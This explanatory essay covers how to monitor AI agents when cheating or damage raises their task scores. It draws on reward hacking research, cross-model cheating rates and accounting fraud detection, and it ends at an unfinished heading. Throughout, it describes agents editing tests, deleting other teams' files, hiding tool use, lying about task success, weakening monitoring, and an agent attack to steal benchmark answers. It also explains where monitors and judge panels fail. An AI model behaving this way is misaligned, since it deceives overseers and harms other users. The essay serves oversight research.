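# Monitoring AI systems when harmful behavior coincides with improved task metrics

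## How a rising score can hide a failure

Developers train, compare and approve AI systems using scores, such as the share of software tests a program passes or the ratings users give a chatbot. These scores stand in for something harder to measure, like whether the software works or the answer is useful. The score that developers base these decisions on is the system's *primary metric*. Monitoring often means watching this metric and investigating when it falls. But some failures raise it. A system can learn to cheat the measure, or it can do the task better in ways that cause damage, and in both cases overseers see an improvement.

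A hypothetical AI coding agent reads bug reports, edits a company's code and runs commands on its servers to fix the bugs. Automated tests grade each repair. The agent passes 70% of the tests in spring and 90% after an update. It may now write better code, or it may have learned to edit the test files so that some tests pass whatever the code does. The code could also be better because the agent has been making room on a crowded shared disk to build and test each repair properly, by deleting large files that another team needs.

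| What the agent does | Reported pass rate | Pass rate on untouched tests | Damage outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes better code | 90% | 90% | None |
| Alters tests | 90% | 70% | None |
| Writes better code by deleting another team's files | 90% | 90% | Lost files |

Altering the tests produces an *inflated gain*, in which the primary metric rises without a matching improvement in the task. Deleting the files produces a *harmful gain*, in which measured performance really rises, but by damaging means or with damage that the metric does not measure.

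A check that catches inflated gains may miss harmful ones, and vice versa. Grading the agent's code against a clean copy of the tests exposes the altered tests but misses the deletions, since the code passes. An alert on deleted files catches the deletions but misses the altered tests. Suppose a check is run on 50 inflated gains and 50 harmful ones and catches 50 in total. It may have caught half of each kind, or all of one and none of the other. Overseers therefore need a separate result for each kind of gain.

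*The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review by Rogero (2026) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. The agents attacked in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests they had to take. Stolen answers would have inflated the score, and the theft itself harmed outsiders.

### Why an alarm on falling performance stays silent

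A simple performance alarm fires when today's score is lower than yesterday's by more than some tolerance, perhaps five points. The invented agent's score rose by twenty points, so no tolerance would make the alarm fire, and a tighter one would only add alarms about ordinary dips. An alarm for unusual rises would fire, but it would also fire on the honest improvement. The pass rate is 90% in every row of the table, so a rule that uses only the pass rate can't distinguish the rows.

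Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an evaluator compresses a many-sided goal into one number, so different behaviors, such as writing a valid proof and fabricating one, can receive the same score.

An alarm that triggers when scores drop can also go off when someone fixes a problem. If an engineer locks the test files to stop the agent from cheating, its pass rate falls from 90% back to 70%, which sets off the alarm.

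### Reward hacking, Goodhart's law and the score-reality gap

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting the measure instead of doing the intended task, for example by altering tests. It doesn't require intent to deceive. Rogero cites an older example in which a simulated boat circled to collect power-ups and never finished its race. Rogero also counts a medical imaging case in which models trained to find pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognize the hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

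Skalse, Howe and colleagues first formally defined the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the proxy reward, which the system optimizes, from the true reward, which its designers care about. A proxy is *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that narrowing the proxy by leaving out some of what matters usually does not make it unhackable.

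Their definition divides the cases differently from the table. It requires true performance to get worse, so an agent that cheats its way to 90% while its real ability stays at 70% might not qualify. If the true reward includes everything the overseers value, including other teams' files, the harmful gain also counts as reward hacking. But in practice nobody can write down the whole true reward, which is a good reason to ask separately whether the agent did the task and whether it did damage.

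The intended task can itself be unclear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a chess match would test "your ability". The model used an available chess engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one, and didn't disclose this use in its final output. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning. Engine use fell to 0 of 5 attempts, and the model lost. Five runs are a small sample, but the difference is large. Hoang reasonably suggests that a model trained to use tools could take "your ability" to include them. An overseer watching only the win rate would have preferred the runs that used the engine.

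*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues describe how this happens in training. Early on, high scores and real quality go together. Stronger optimization then pushes the model toward unusual outputs that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, and superficial features can dominate the scores of those outputs. If the measure is user approval, for instance, flattery may score higher than accuracy. This problem became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

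The *score-reality gap* is the score minus the true progress, wherever someone can check the true progress. For the agent that alters tests it is 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points. For the agent that deletes files it is zero, so even a perfect measurement of the gap would miss the harmful gain. (Wang and colleagues use a "proxy gap" with the opposite sign, truth minus score.)

A positive gap does not prove cheating either. An agent may write a calendar function that fails on February 29, and the tests may not include that date. The score is then too high, though nobody manipulated it. This is an *honest failure*, a run that falls short through ordinary error. If a monitor flags every such bug as fraud, its false alarms will soon exhaust the people who read them.

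### Measuring a monitor

A *monitor* is a person, rule, statistic or model that examines a system's behavior and raises alarms. Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 high-scoring runs, 20 of which are bad. The *base rate*, the share of reviewed runs that are bad, is 2%. If the monitor flags 18 of the 20 bad runs, its *recall* is 90%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 good runs, its *false-alarm rate* is 5%. Even with those rates, only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are for bad runs.

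Many monitors give each run a suspicion score and let the user choose the cutoff. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a random bad run scores higher than a random good one. Suppose two bad runs score 9 and 4, and three good runs score 6, 3 and 1. The bad run scores higher in five of the six pairs of one bad and one good run, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. The AUC is useful for comparing monitors because it does not depend on the base rate of bad runs, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how many alarms will be false.

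### Training, evaluation and deployment

An overseer can watch a system during training, when the developer repeatedly adjusts the model so that it scores higher. If the model cheats successfully, the cheating spoils that result, and the adjustment makes the model more likely to cheat the same way again.

During *evaluation*, the developer or an outside tester runs the model on set tasks to judge how capable or safe it is. Cheating on those tasks makes that judgment unreliable. According to Rogero, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one coding benchmark.

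In *deployment*, the model works for real users. There is often no answer key, and the damage is to real files and accounts. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found high rates of lying about whether a task had succeeded and of weakening monitoring or review. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

Public complaints give a rougher picture. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* describes the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, which lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier sorted the reports into overlapping categories, putting 622 under destructive actions and 45 under test tampering. The reports are unverified, and the imbalance may largely reflect what users notice. People notice a deleted folder but can easily overlook an altered test, especially when all the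 tests pass.

### How common the problem is now

The most recent comparison across models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched publicly on December 1, 2026. It measures reward hacking in 20 models and gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

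The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each. Google's Gemini 4 models range from 8.0% to 19.5%, four open-weight models from 16.6% to 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 is at 50.9%. The uncertainty is large because there were so few repeats, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top of the table are therefore unreliable, but the uncertainty cannot explain the gap between the top and the bottom.

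This spread in cheating rates changes how likely an alarm is to be real. With the monitor from the earlier example, which has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, about one alarm in eight is real if the system cheats in 0.8% of runs, compared with about 97 in 100 if it cheats in 62.8% of runs.

Gray Swan's rate also combines the two kinds of gain, because its definition of cheating covers both tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries on the way to a goal. Faisal describes a run in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The deletion did free up space, so this was a harmful gain. A low overall rate means both kinds are rare, but a buyer can't tell from a middling one which kind to guard against. On harmful actions, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was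 significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive steps, such as causing data loss, in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

Whether more capable models cheat more often is in dispute. Rogero's review for MIRI, from September 2026, collects findings that point in different directions:

- Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that more capable models generally hack more, except for OpenAI's GPT models.
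- ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of how readily models exploit test cases, showed the same trend, except for Anthropic's Claude models.
- SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, showed the opposite trend, with less hacking overall from more capable models.
- METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same test setup.

The tracker's figures fit SpecBench better, if newer models count as more capable: Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. But developers change their training between releases, so a falling rate may have little to do with capability. Task difficulty also complicates the comparison. Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that did not hack the standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions. A stronger model gets stuck less often on a fixed set of tasks, so it has less reason to cheat on them,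 but it has more ways to cheat on tasks at the edge of its ability. Both trends could therefore be real. The sources disagree less about sophistication. Rogero and the forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* both describe a move from accidental discoveries to deliberate exploits.

Counts of cheating depend on how it is detected. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that studies usually rely on human inspectors or AI judges, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants exploitable flaws in the tasks, so that a program can record whether an agent used one. Audits of individual runs can also find far more cheating than earlier estimates suggest. For example, Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found it in 37.1% of passes on a set of cybersecurity tasks.

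Even with perfect detection, a model would not have one fixed rate of cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When they were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. A company that takes its base rate from tests of single agents could therefore greatly underestimate how often the same agents cheat in a team.

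## Deciding which signals are worth watching

When a score jumps, an overseer can look at many other things, such as which files the agent changed, how long it ran, or how another grader rated the result. Most of these won't help distinguish an honest gain from a bad one. An *informative signal* is an observation whose probability differs between bad and honest high-scoring runs.

A useful signal has to distinguish harmful from legitimate high-scoring runs. Error messages are common when a coding agent fails and rare when it succeeds, so they predict failure well. But an agent that altered the tests and an agent that fixed the bug may both finish without any error messages, in which case counting them doesn't help tell the two agents apart.

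### How much a signal changes the odds

The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is its probability in bad high-scoring runs divided by its probability in honest ones. A ratio above 1 is a reason for suspicion, a ratio below 1 is a reason for reassurance, and a signal with a ratio of exactly 1 is useless. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, turns the ratio into a conclusion with one multiplication:

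odds after seeing the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds that a gain is bad are the probability that it is bad divided by the probability that it is honest. Suppose 5% of large gains are bad, and an alert on changes to the test files fires in 40% of bad runs and 1% of honest ones. Before the alert, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The alert is 40 times as likely in a bad run as in an honest one, so when it fires, the odds are multiplied by 40. They become 40 to 19, which is a probability of 40/59, or 68%. In a set of 1,000 large gains, 50 would be bad and 950 honest, and the alert would fire on 20 of the bad ones and about 10 of the honest ones.

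Now suppose the agent runs the tests just before finishing in 98% of bad runs and 95% of honest ones. The ratio for this signal is 1.03, so the probability that a run is bad stays at 5%. Someone who studied only the bad runs would find the signal in nearly all of them and might well build an alarm on it.

The absence of a signal also has a likelihood ratio. The file alert is absent in 60% of bad runs and 99% of honest ones, a ratio of 0.61, so its absence lowers the probability that a run is bad only from 5% to 3%. Thirty of the 50 bad runs go unflagged. The alert is useful for identifying suspicious runs, but its absence is weak evidence that a run is honest.

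Inflated and harmful gains need separate ratios, just as they need separate recall figures. Estimating either ratio requires runs whose true status is known, which benchmarks with planted flaws, like Efroni's, can provide.

The ratios of several signals can be multiplied together only if the signals occur independently within each group, bad and honest. Two alerts that meet this condition, each with a ratio of 40, give a combined ratio of 1,600 and a probability of about 99%. If the second alert instead reads the same file log as the first and fires whenever the first does, it adds no information, and the probability stays at 68%.

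### What a signal must add to the score

Economists studied the same problem in the design of pay. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) asked when an employer who sees a worker's output but not the worker's effort should also base pay on another signal. His answer, now called the *informativeness principle*, is that a signal is valuable if and only if it provides information about what the worker did beyond what the output reveals.

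In symbols, let x be the output, y the extra signal and a the worker's action. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

The worker's action appears only in the second factor and the signal y only in the first, so once the employer knows the output, the probability of seeing y is the same whatever the worker did. This is the likelihood-ratio test with the output held fixed. For someone overseeing an AI system, the output is the task score.

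Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates the principle with burglary insurance. If a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how large the loss is, the break-in is evidence of carelessness and the size of the loss adds no further evidence. The insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest.

A signal can also be useful without measuring the worker. In the 1979 paper, a repairer's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running, but the machine can stop because of a component the repairer doesn't control. Learning which component failed improves the contract because it helps distinguish poor work from bad luck. Task difficulty can play this role for an AI system. If this month's bug reports were easier than last month's, an honest agent's score would have risen anyway.

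The result assumes that the worker dislikes both risk and effort, that both sides can observe the signal, and that using it costs nothing. The original proof also considers only small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) shows how this last assumption can fail. A manager might shirk, or might turn up every day and spend the firm's money on a pet project that is unlikely to succeed. Hours in the office are informative about shirking but worthless if the manager is mainly tempted by the pet project. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) finds that when limited liability stops the employer from pushing pay below a floor, even an informative signal may have no value for the contract.

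The pay floor matters less to an overseer, who is classifying runs rather than setting a wage. The office-hours problem matters a great deal, because a signal chosen to catch one kind of misbehavior can miss another completely. The effort of checking a signal also matters a great deal, and Holmström points out that the theorem doesn't give the size of a signal's value. A signal that appears in 98% of bad runs and 95% of honest ones passes the theorem's test, but it separates the two too weakly to justify an afternoon of a reviewer's time.

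Holmström suggests that an employer can save money by paying for the extra signal only when output is bad, and many employers do this. That works if the worry is laziness. If the worry is an inflated gain, the rule needs to be reversed, because the runs to inspect are the ones with good output.

### What selecting for a high score does

Developers keep the version of a model that scores best, and training reinforces the answers that score best. Both processes also favor versions and answers that were scored too high by mistake, even when the model has not gamed the metric.

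We model the score as M = V + E, where V is the true value and E is the error. We assume that V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. V has variance 1 and E has variance s, so s measures how noisy the score is relative to real differences in quality. The variance of M is then 1 + s.

Consider the quantity V − M/(1 + s). Its covariance with M is 1 − (1 + s)/(1 + s) = 0. For variables like these, which are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence. Learning the score therefore doesn't change the expected value of this quantity, which is zero, and it follows that:

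expected V, given M = m, is m/(1 + s)

If s = 0.25, a run that scores 3 has an expected true value of 3/1.25 = 2.4, and the other 0.6 is expected to be error. If s = 1, its expected true value is 1.5, so half the score is expected to be error.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same formula for reward models, which are models trained to score another model's answers. The formula implies that true value should keep rising with the score, only more slowly. In the paper's experiments true value eventually fell, so this kind of selection can't have been the only cause. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes the two problems. *Regressional Goodhart* is the discount just derived, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. *Extremal Goodhart* is the breakdown that Wang and colleagues describe, when strong optimization reaches unusual outputs. An overseer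 who knows s can correct for regressional Goodhart by lowering the score. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply.

The derivation assumes that V and E are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. If the covariance of V and E is c, the multiplier 1/(1 + s) becomes (1 + c)/(1 + s + 2c). The paper analyzes the case where true value varies more than the error does, and there the multiplier is always positive. It can be negative when errors vary more and gaming the score takes effort away from the real work, and then the highest-scoring runs are worse than average in expectation. With s = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the multiplier is −0.25, and a run that scores 3 has an expected true value of −0.75.

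### When a second score helps

We can't tell from the score alone how much of a 3 is error. A natural remedy is to add a second metric, N = V + F, with its own error F. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels the true value V and leaves only the errors: M − N = E − F.

Suppose all three variances are 1 and the errors are independent. The first score is 3, so the expected true value is 1.5. The estimate falls to 1 if the second score is 0 and rises to 2 if it is 3. Now suppose the two metrics make exactly the same error. The second score is then always 3, so the agreement adds no information and the estimate stays at 1.5. Real cases fall in between. Any error the metrics share cancels out of the gap between their scores, so a second metric can expose only the part of E that is independent of its own errors.

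Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this result for panels of AI judges (models that grade other models' answers). If an answer's true quality were higher by any amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would be unchanged. So no analysis of the judges' scores alone, including how far they disagree, can rule out an error that all the judges share. Ruling it out requires information from outside the panel, such as the result of a program that checks the answer exactly.

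In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much error AI judges share. Nine models from seven families labeled the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and Kohli compared the labels with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with correlation r, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is k/(1 + (k − 1)r), which here is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

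Kohli's exact figures may not carry over to monitoring, because the sample included many items on which people disagree and nobody was trying to fool the judges. But the pattern recurs in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which finds that ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed doesn't remove their shared errors.

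Optimizing a model against a panel of evaluators makes the problem of shared errors worse, because optimization searches for errors that the whole panel misses. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the models share some error patterns. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several evaluators improved at first, but with longer training, the evaluators' combined reward kept rising while accuracy on a set of math problems fell.

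### When errors have heavy tails

The analysis so far assumed normally distributed errors, which are almost never enormous. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. File sizes and financial returns are often heavy-tailed. The error of a score is plausibly heavy-tailed too if an agent can occasionally break the score, for instance by writing its own result into the grader's output.

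*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the expected true value of the selected runs changes as the selection threshold rises without limit. If value and error are again independent and true value has no upper bound, the result depends on the tails of their distributions. When the error has a light enough tail, the expected true value also rises without limit. When the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value falls back to the average over all runs, so selecting on an extreme score is no better than picking at random.

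If the error in a score is normally distributed with variance 1, a run with true value 2 is about 55 times as likely to score 3 as a run with true value 0, and this advantage grows at higher scores. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². To score above 100, the better run needs an error above 98 and the other needs one above 100, so the better run is only about 4% more likely to score that high. As the threshold rises, this advantage shrinks toward zero, because nearly every run above it got there through a huge error and its true value made almost no difference.

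Heavy tails can also make the score misleading among the top runs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value, score and value can become negatively correlated among the highest scores. It suggests that even when a metric has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, selecting fewer than roughly the top 14% can be counterproductive.

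It is less clear whether real scores behave like this. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models and found that the rewards looked light-tailed, which they take as a sign that the errors are too. But light tails guarantee little when the error depends on a run's true quality. In one example they construct, the score is noisy for runs of ordinary quality and exact for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from ordinary runs.

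A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so its distribution can't have an unbounded tail, but a rare exploit that earns a perfect score has a similar effect. If 1% of runs rewrite the grader and score 100%, while one honest run in a thousand gets a perfect score, about 91% of the perfect scores come from runs that rewrote the grader. Holmström describes the same effect in pay, where higher output can sometimes be evidence of lower effort. An extreme score can therefore be an informative signal by itself, even though an ordinary rise is not.

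### Three questions to ask of a signal

Overseers often have to choose signals before they have enough labeled runs to estimate a likelihood ratio. Until then, three questions can help them choose, though a signal can do well on any one of them and still be useless.

**Is the signal outside what is being optimized?** If training rewards a signal, or developers use it to choose between versions, selection will make it less accurate, just as it does the score. A signal outside the optimization can still share the score's blind spots, even if it comes from a second AI judge that took no part in training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake, and so overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. A signal can also become part of the optimization later, as when a team keeps retraining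 until an alert stops firing.

**Is it hard to fake?** A signal has to be harder to produce for a bad run than for an honest one. Good legal analysis tends to cite authorities and use technical terms, but a model can produce both without doing the analysis. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training made a legal-reasoning model wordier and increased its use of citations and jargon, but did not make it more correct. The model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. A signal can also be hard to fake and still not help. Long days at the office don't distinguish the manager with the pet project from an honest manager, because both really do work them.

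A signal is worth watching if real work necessarily produces it, because its absence is then strong evidence that the work wasn't done. At the American bank Wells Fargo, some managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The number of accounts rose, but Holmström notes that they had no real activity, and customers who want an account normally use it. Fraud auditors apply the same idea when they compare reported revenue with nonfinancial measures such as headcount.

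A trace that honest work almost always leaves is useful only while it is hard to fake. Suppose 99% of honest runs leave the trace and 30% of bad runs do. A missing trace then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.01 = 70, which raises the probability that a run is bad from 5% to 79%. If bad runs start leaving the trace 98% of the time, the ratio drops to 2, and a missing trace raises the probability only to about 10%.

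Looking for missing evidence of work won't catch harmful gains. The agent that deletes another team's files also repairs the code, so it leaves every trace that an honest repair would. The overseer has to look instead for traces that the damage itself must leave, such as a deletion entry in a file log that the agent can't edit.

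## Comparing reported results with independent figures, as fraud auditors do

Accounting fraud is a close precedent for inflated task metrics. A company's managers report a result, investors reward them when it improves, and the managers control most of the evidence behind it, such as invoices, contracts and stock records. An AI agent that can edit the tests it has to pass is in a similar position. Unlike people who study AI agents, accounting researchers have a long record of companies that regulators later accused of fraud. They can search the figures those companies published at the time for comparisons that would have exposed them.

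### Profit without cash

*Revenue* is the value of what a company sells in a year, and *profit* is revenue minus costs. Accountants normally record a sale when the company delivers the goods, even if the customer pays months later. *Cash flow from operations* is the money received from customers minus the money spent on running the business. Profit and cash flow differ by the year's *accruals*, which are entries for money that has not yet changed hands. A typical accrual is an increase in *receivables*, the amount that customers owe.

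Suppose a company sells $1 million of lamps every year, spends $900,000 making them, and ends each year with customers owing it $50,000. One year its managers also invoice nonexistent customers for $200,000.

| | Real sales only | With fictitious sales |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Costs | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Profit | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Cash flow from operations | $100,000 | $100,000 |
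| Accruals (profit minus cash flow) | $0 | $200,000 |
| Receivables at the end of the year | $50,000 | $250,000 |

Profit triples and cash flow doesn't change. The fraud also gets harder to hide the following year. Nobody will pay the false invoices, so the managers must either write them off, which lowers profit, or leave them in the books. Just to keep revenue at $1.2 million, they have to invent another $200,000 of sales, and receivables grow to $450,000.

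A gap between profit and cash flow doesn't prove fraud, because an honest company that wins a large customer in December will have one too. Some frauds also leave no gap. In *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011) expected companies that misstated their accounts to exaggerate sales on credit, but found that cash sales (sales minus the increase in receivables) also grew unusually fast. They grew by an average of 49% a year, compared with 21% at public companies in general. Many of the companies were expanding. Others had arranged real transactions that shouldn't have counted as sales, for example by shipping goods that the customer was free to return.

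### Growth without more staff or space

A company that really grows by a fifth usually needs more people, shops or floor space. Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009), in *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, tested whether fraudulent companies report growth without adding these. They started with companies that the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had charged with misreporting revenue in an annual report. Students on auditing courses paired each one with a competitor that had not committed fraud. Brazel and colleagues then measured both companies' growth from the year before the fraud to the first year of the fraud.

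The comparison with staff numbers covered 110 fraudulent companies and 110 others. *Failing The Sniff Test*, a news release from Brazel's university, NC State, reports that revenue growth exceeded employee growth by about 20% in the fraudulent companies and about 4% in the others. A smaller comparison, of 50 fraudulent companies and 50 others, used measures of capacity such as the number of shops or the area of the factories. The mismatch was again larger in the fraudulent companies, and it still helped to identify fraud when the researchers took other known warning signs into account.

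Companies publish their staff numbers and floor space in the same annual filings as their revenue, so managers could falsify those too. The size of the gap suggests most didn't. Staff and buildings are also easier for an outsider to check than an invoice. If every auditor relied on headcount, though, managers would have more reason to falsify it.

Brazel told the freelance writer Meyer that, as a rule of thumb, a gap of about 10% is no great concern but one of 20% or more deserves a look. The lamp company, whose revenue grew by 20% with no new staff, would just meet that threshold. The average gap among the fraudulent companies was also 20%, so a 20% cutoff would miss about half of them if their gaps were spread evenly around the average. We can't tell from the study how many honest companies the rule would flag across the whole market, because half of the companies in the sample were fraudulent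 and fraud is much rarer in the market.

### Growth beyond the industry's

In *Auditor Use of Benchmarks to Assess Fraud Risk*, Brazel, Jones and Lian (2020) surveyed 30 auditors about the comparisons they use, then examined 429 frauds that the SEC had documented between 1994 and 2014, along with public companies that had not committed fraud. The auditors relied mainly on a company's figures from the previous year and on relationships within its accounts, but neither was a good indicator of fraud. Brazel says in NC State's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* that the usefulness of these comparisons varied over the 20 years and that sometimes they didn't work at all.

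The best indicator was how much faster a company's revenue grew than its industry's. Fraudulent companies outgrew their industries by an average of 17.2%, while other companies did so by 4.8%, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. Comparisons of revenue growth with employee growth and with cash flow growth were also significant, but the summary gives much smaller differences, of 3.7% for employees and 6.6% for cash flow. The employee comparison therefore looks weaker than it did in 2009, when the sample was smaller and each fraudulent company had a hand-picked competitor. Only 12 of the auditors surveyed (40%) said they used industry data at the planning stage.

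A company's past figures may be a poor standard because they can already be misleading. Dechow and colleagues found that accruals were at least as high in the years just before a misstatement as during it. The managers may have started by stretching the accounting rules legally, or they may have built up inventory and extended credit because they expected growth that never came. An overseer who compares a new AI model with its predecessor has the same problem if the predecessor was already exploiting the tests.

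Comparing a company with its industry can also expose fraud when the company's reported figures haven't risen. Brazel and colleagues found that when revenue fell across a whole industry, some companies used fraud to avoid reporting the same fall. Neither an alarm for falling revenue nor one for unusual growth would go off. The equivalent in AI would be one coding agent staying at 70% in a month when the bug reports get harder and every other agent drops from 70% to 55%.

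The comparison is only useful if most of the industry is honest, because an agent that cheats about as often as its peers won't stand out. The comparison will also flag a company whose product is much better, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

### The M-score and the F-score

Accountants have also combined several warning signs into formulas. *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (Beneish, 1999) introduced what is now known as the M-score, developed by comparing known manipulators with 2,332 other companies from the same industries and years. Dechow and colleagues built the F-score from a larger record, reading 2,190 SEC enforcement releases and finding 676 companies that had misstated their accounts. Both formulas multiply each input by a weight and add the results.

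| Input | M-score | F-score | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receivables | Yes | Yes | Sales that nobody has paid for |
| Accruals | Yes | Yes | Profit without cash |
| Inventory | No | Yes | Overstated stock, which makes the cost of sales look lower |
| Assets that are hard to value | Yes | Yes | Room for managers to change estimates |
| Sales growth | Yes | Yes, cash sales only | Expansion, and pressure to keep it up |
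| Profitability | Yes, gross margin | Yes, return on assets | Worsening results that managers may want to hide |
| New shares or debt | No | Yes | A reason to impress investors |
| Depreciation, overheads and level of debt | Yes | No | Lesser signs of manipulation or pressure |

Some of these inputs are traces of manipulation, and others are conditions that make it easier or more tempting. At the lamp company, receivables rise from 5% of sales to about 21%. The M-score's receivables index divides this year's ratio by last year's, so it is about 4.2, where 1 would mean no change. But the false sales also lift the profit margin from 10% to 25%. The M-score treats a falling margin as a warning sign, so the fraud has improved a figure that would otherwise have counted against the company.

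Opportunity and motive affect the F-score more than traces of manipulation do. Dechow and colleagues took an average company and changed one input at a time. Moving its share of "soft" assets (those other than cash, property and equipment) from the lower to the upper quartile raised the score from 0.49 to 1.08. Issuing shares or debt raised it from 0.31 to 0.87. Moving receivables from the lower to the upper quartile raised it only from 0.68 to 0.78.

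The F-score is the estimated probability that a company has misstated its accounts, divided by the average probability for all companies. The energy company Enron, which collapsed after a fraud, shows how it works. Its weighted inputs for 2000 add up to z = −4.575, and the formula converts this sum into a probability:

p = e^z / (1 + e^z) = 0.0102

The estimated probability that Enron's accounts were misstated was 0.0102. The base rate in the sample was 0.0037 (494 misstatements in 133,461 company-years), so Enron's F-score is 0.0102/0.0037, or about 2.76. Dechow and colleagues class any score above 2.45 as high risk, even though Enron's score corresponds to only about a 1% chance of misstatement.

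With a cutoff of 1.00, the F-score flagged 68.6% of the misstatements and 36.3% of the other company-years, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. An auditor would have had to investigate 143 cases for each misstatement found. With a cutoff of 2.45, the F-score flagged 18.8% of the misstatements and 5% of the other company-years. The ratio rose to almost 3.8, and the number of cases to investigate per misstatement found fell to about 73.

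Dechow and colleagues added employee numbers, leases and stock returns to their basic formula, but this barely changed how many misstatements it caught. On the same set of companies, the basic formula caught 238 of 354 and the larger one 237. Employee growth is still a useful check for an auditor who has nothing else, but it seems to add little when the figures in the basic formula are available.

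Beneish reported that the M-score identified about half of the manipulators before the public found out. Newer models nearly double its success rate but flag many more honest companies, according to the Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches. In the school's example of 10,000 companies, 60 of them frauds, a newer model finds 42 of the frauds but also flags 3,976 honest companies. *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) compared seven models and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud it caught. Auditors rarely use such models, partly because their lawyers worry that false alarms could lead to lawsuits.

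Most of these false alarms come from the low base rate. If 5% of an AI agent's large gains were bad, a signal with the same likelihood ratio as the F-score's strict cutoff would be right about one time in six instead of one time in 73. A signal too weak for the stock market could therefore be useful for monitoring an agent that cheats often.

### Success as a reason to look

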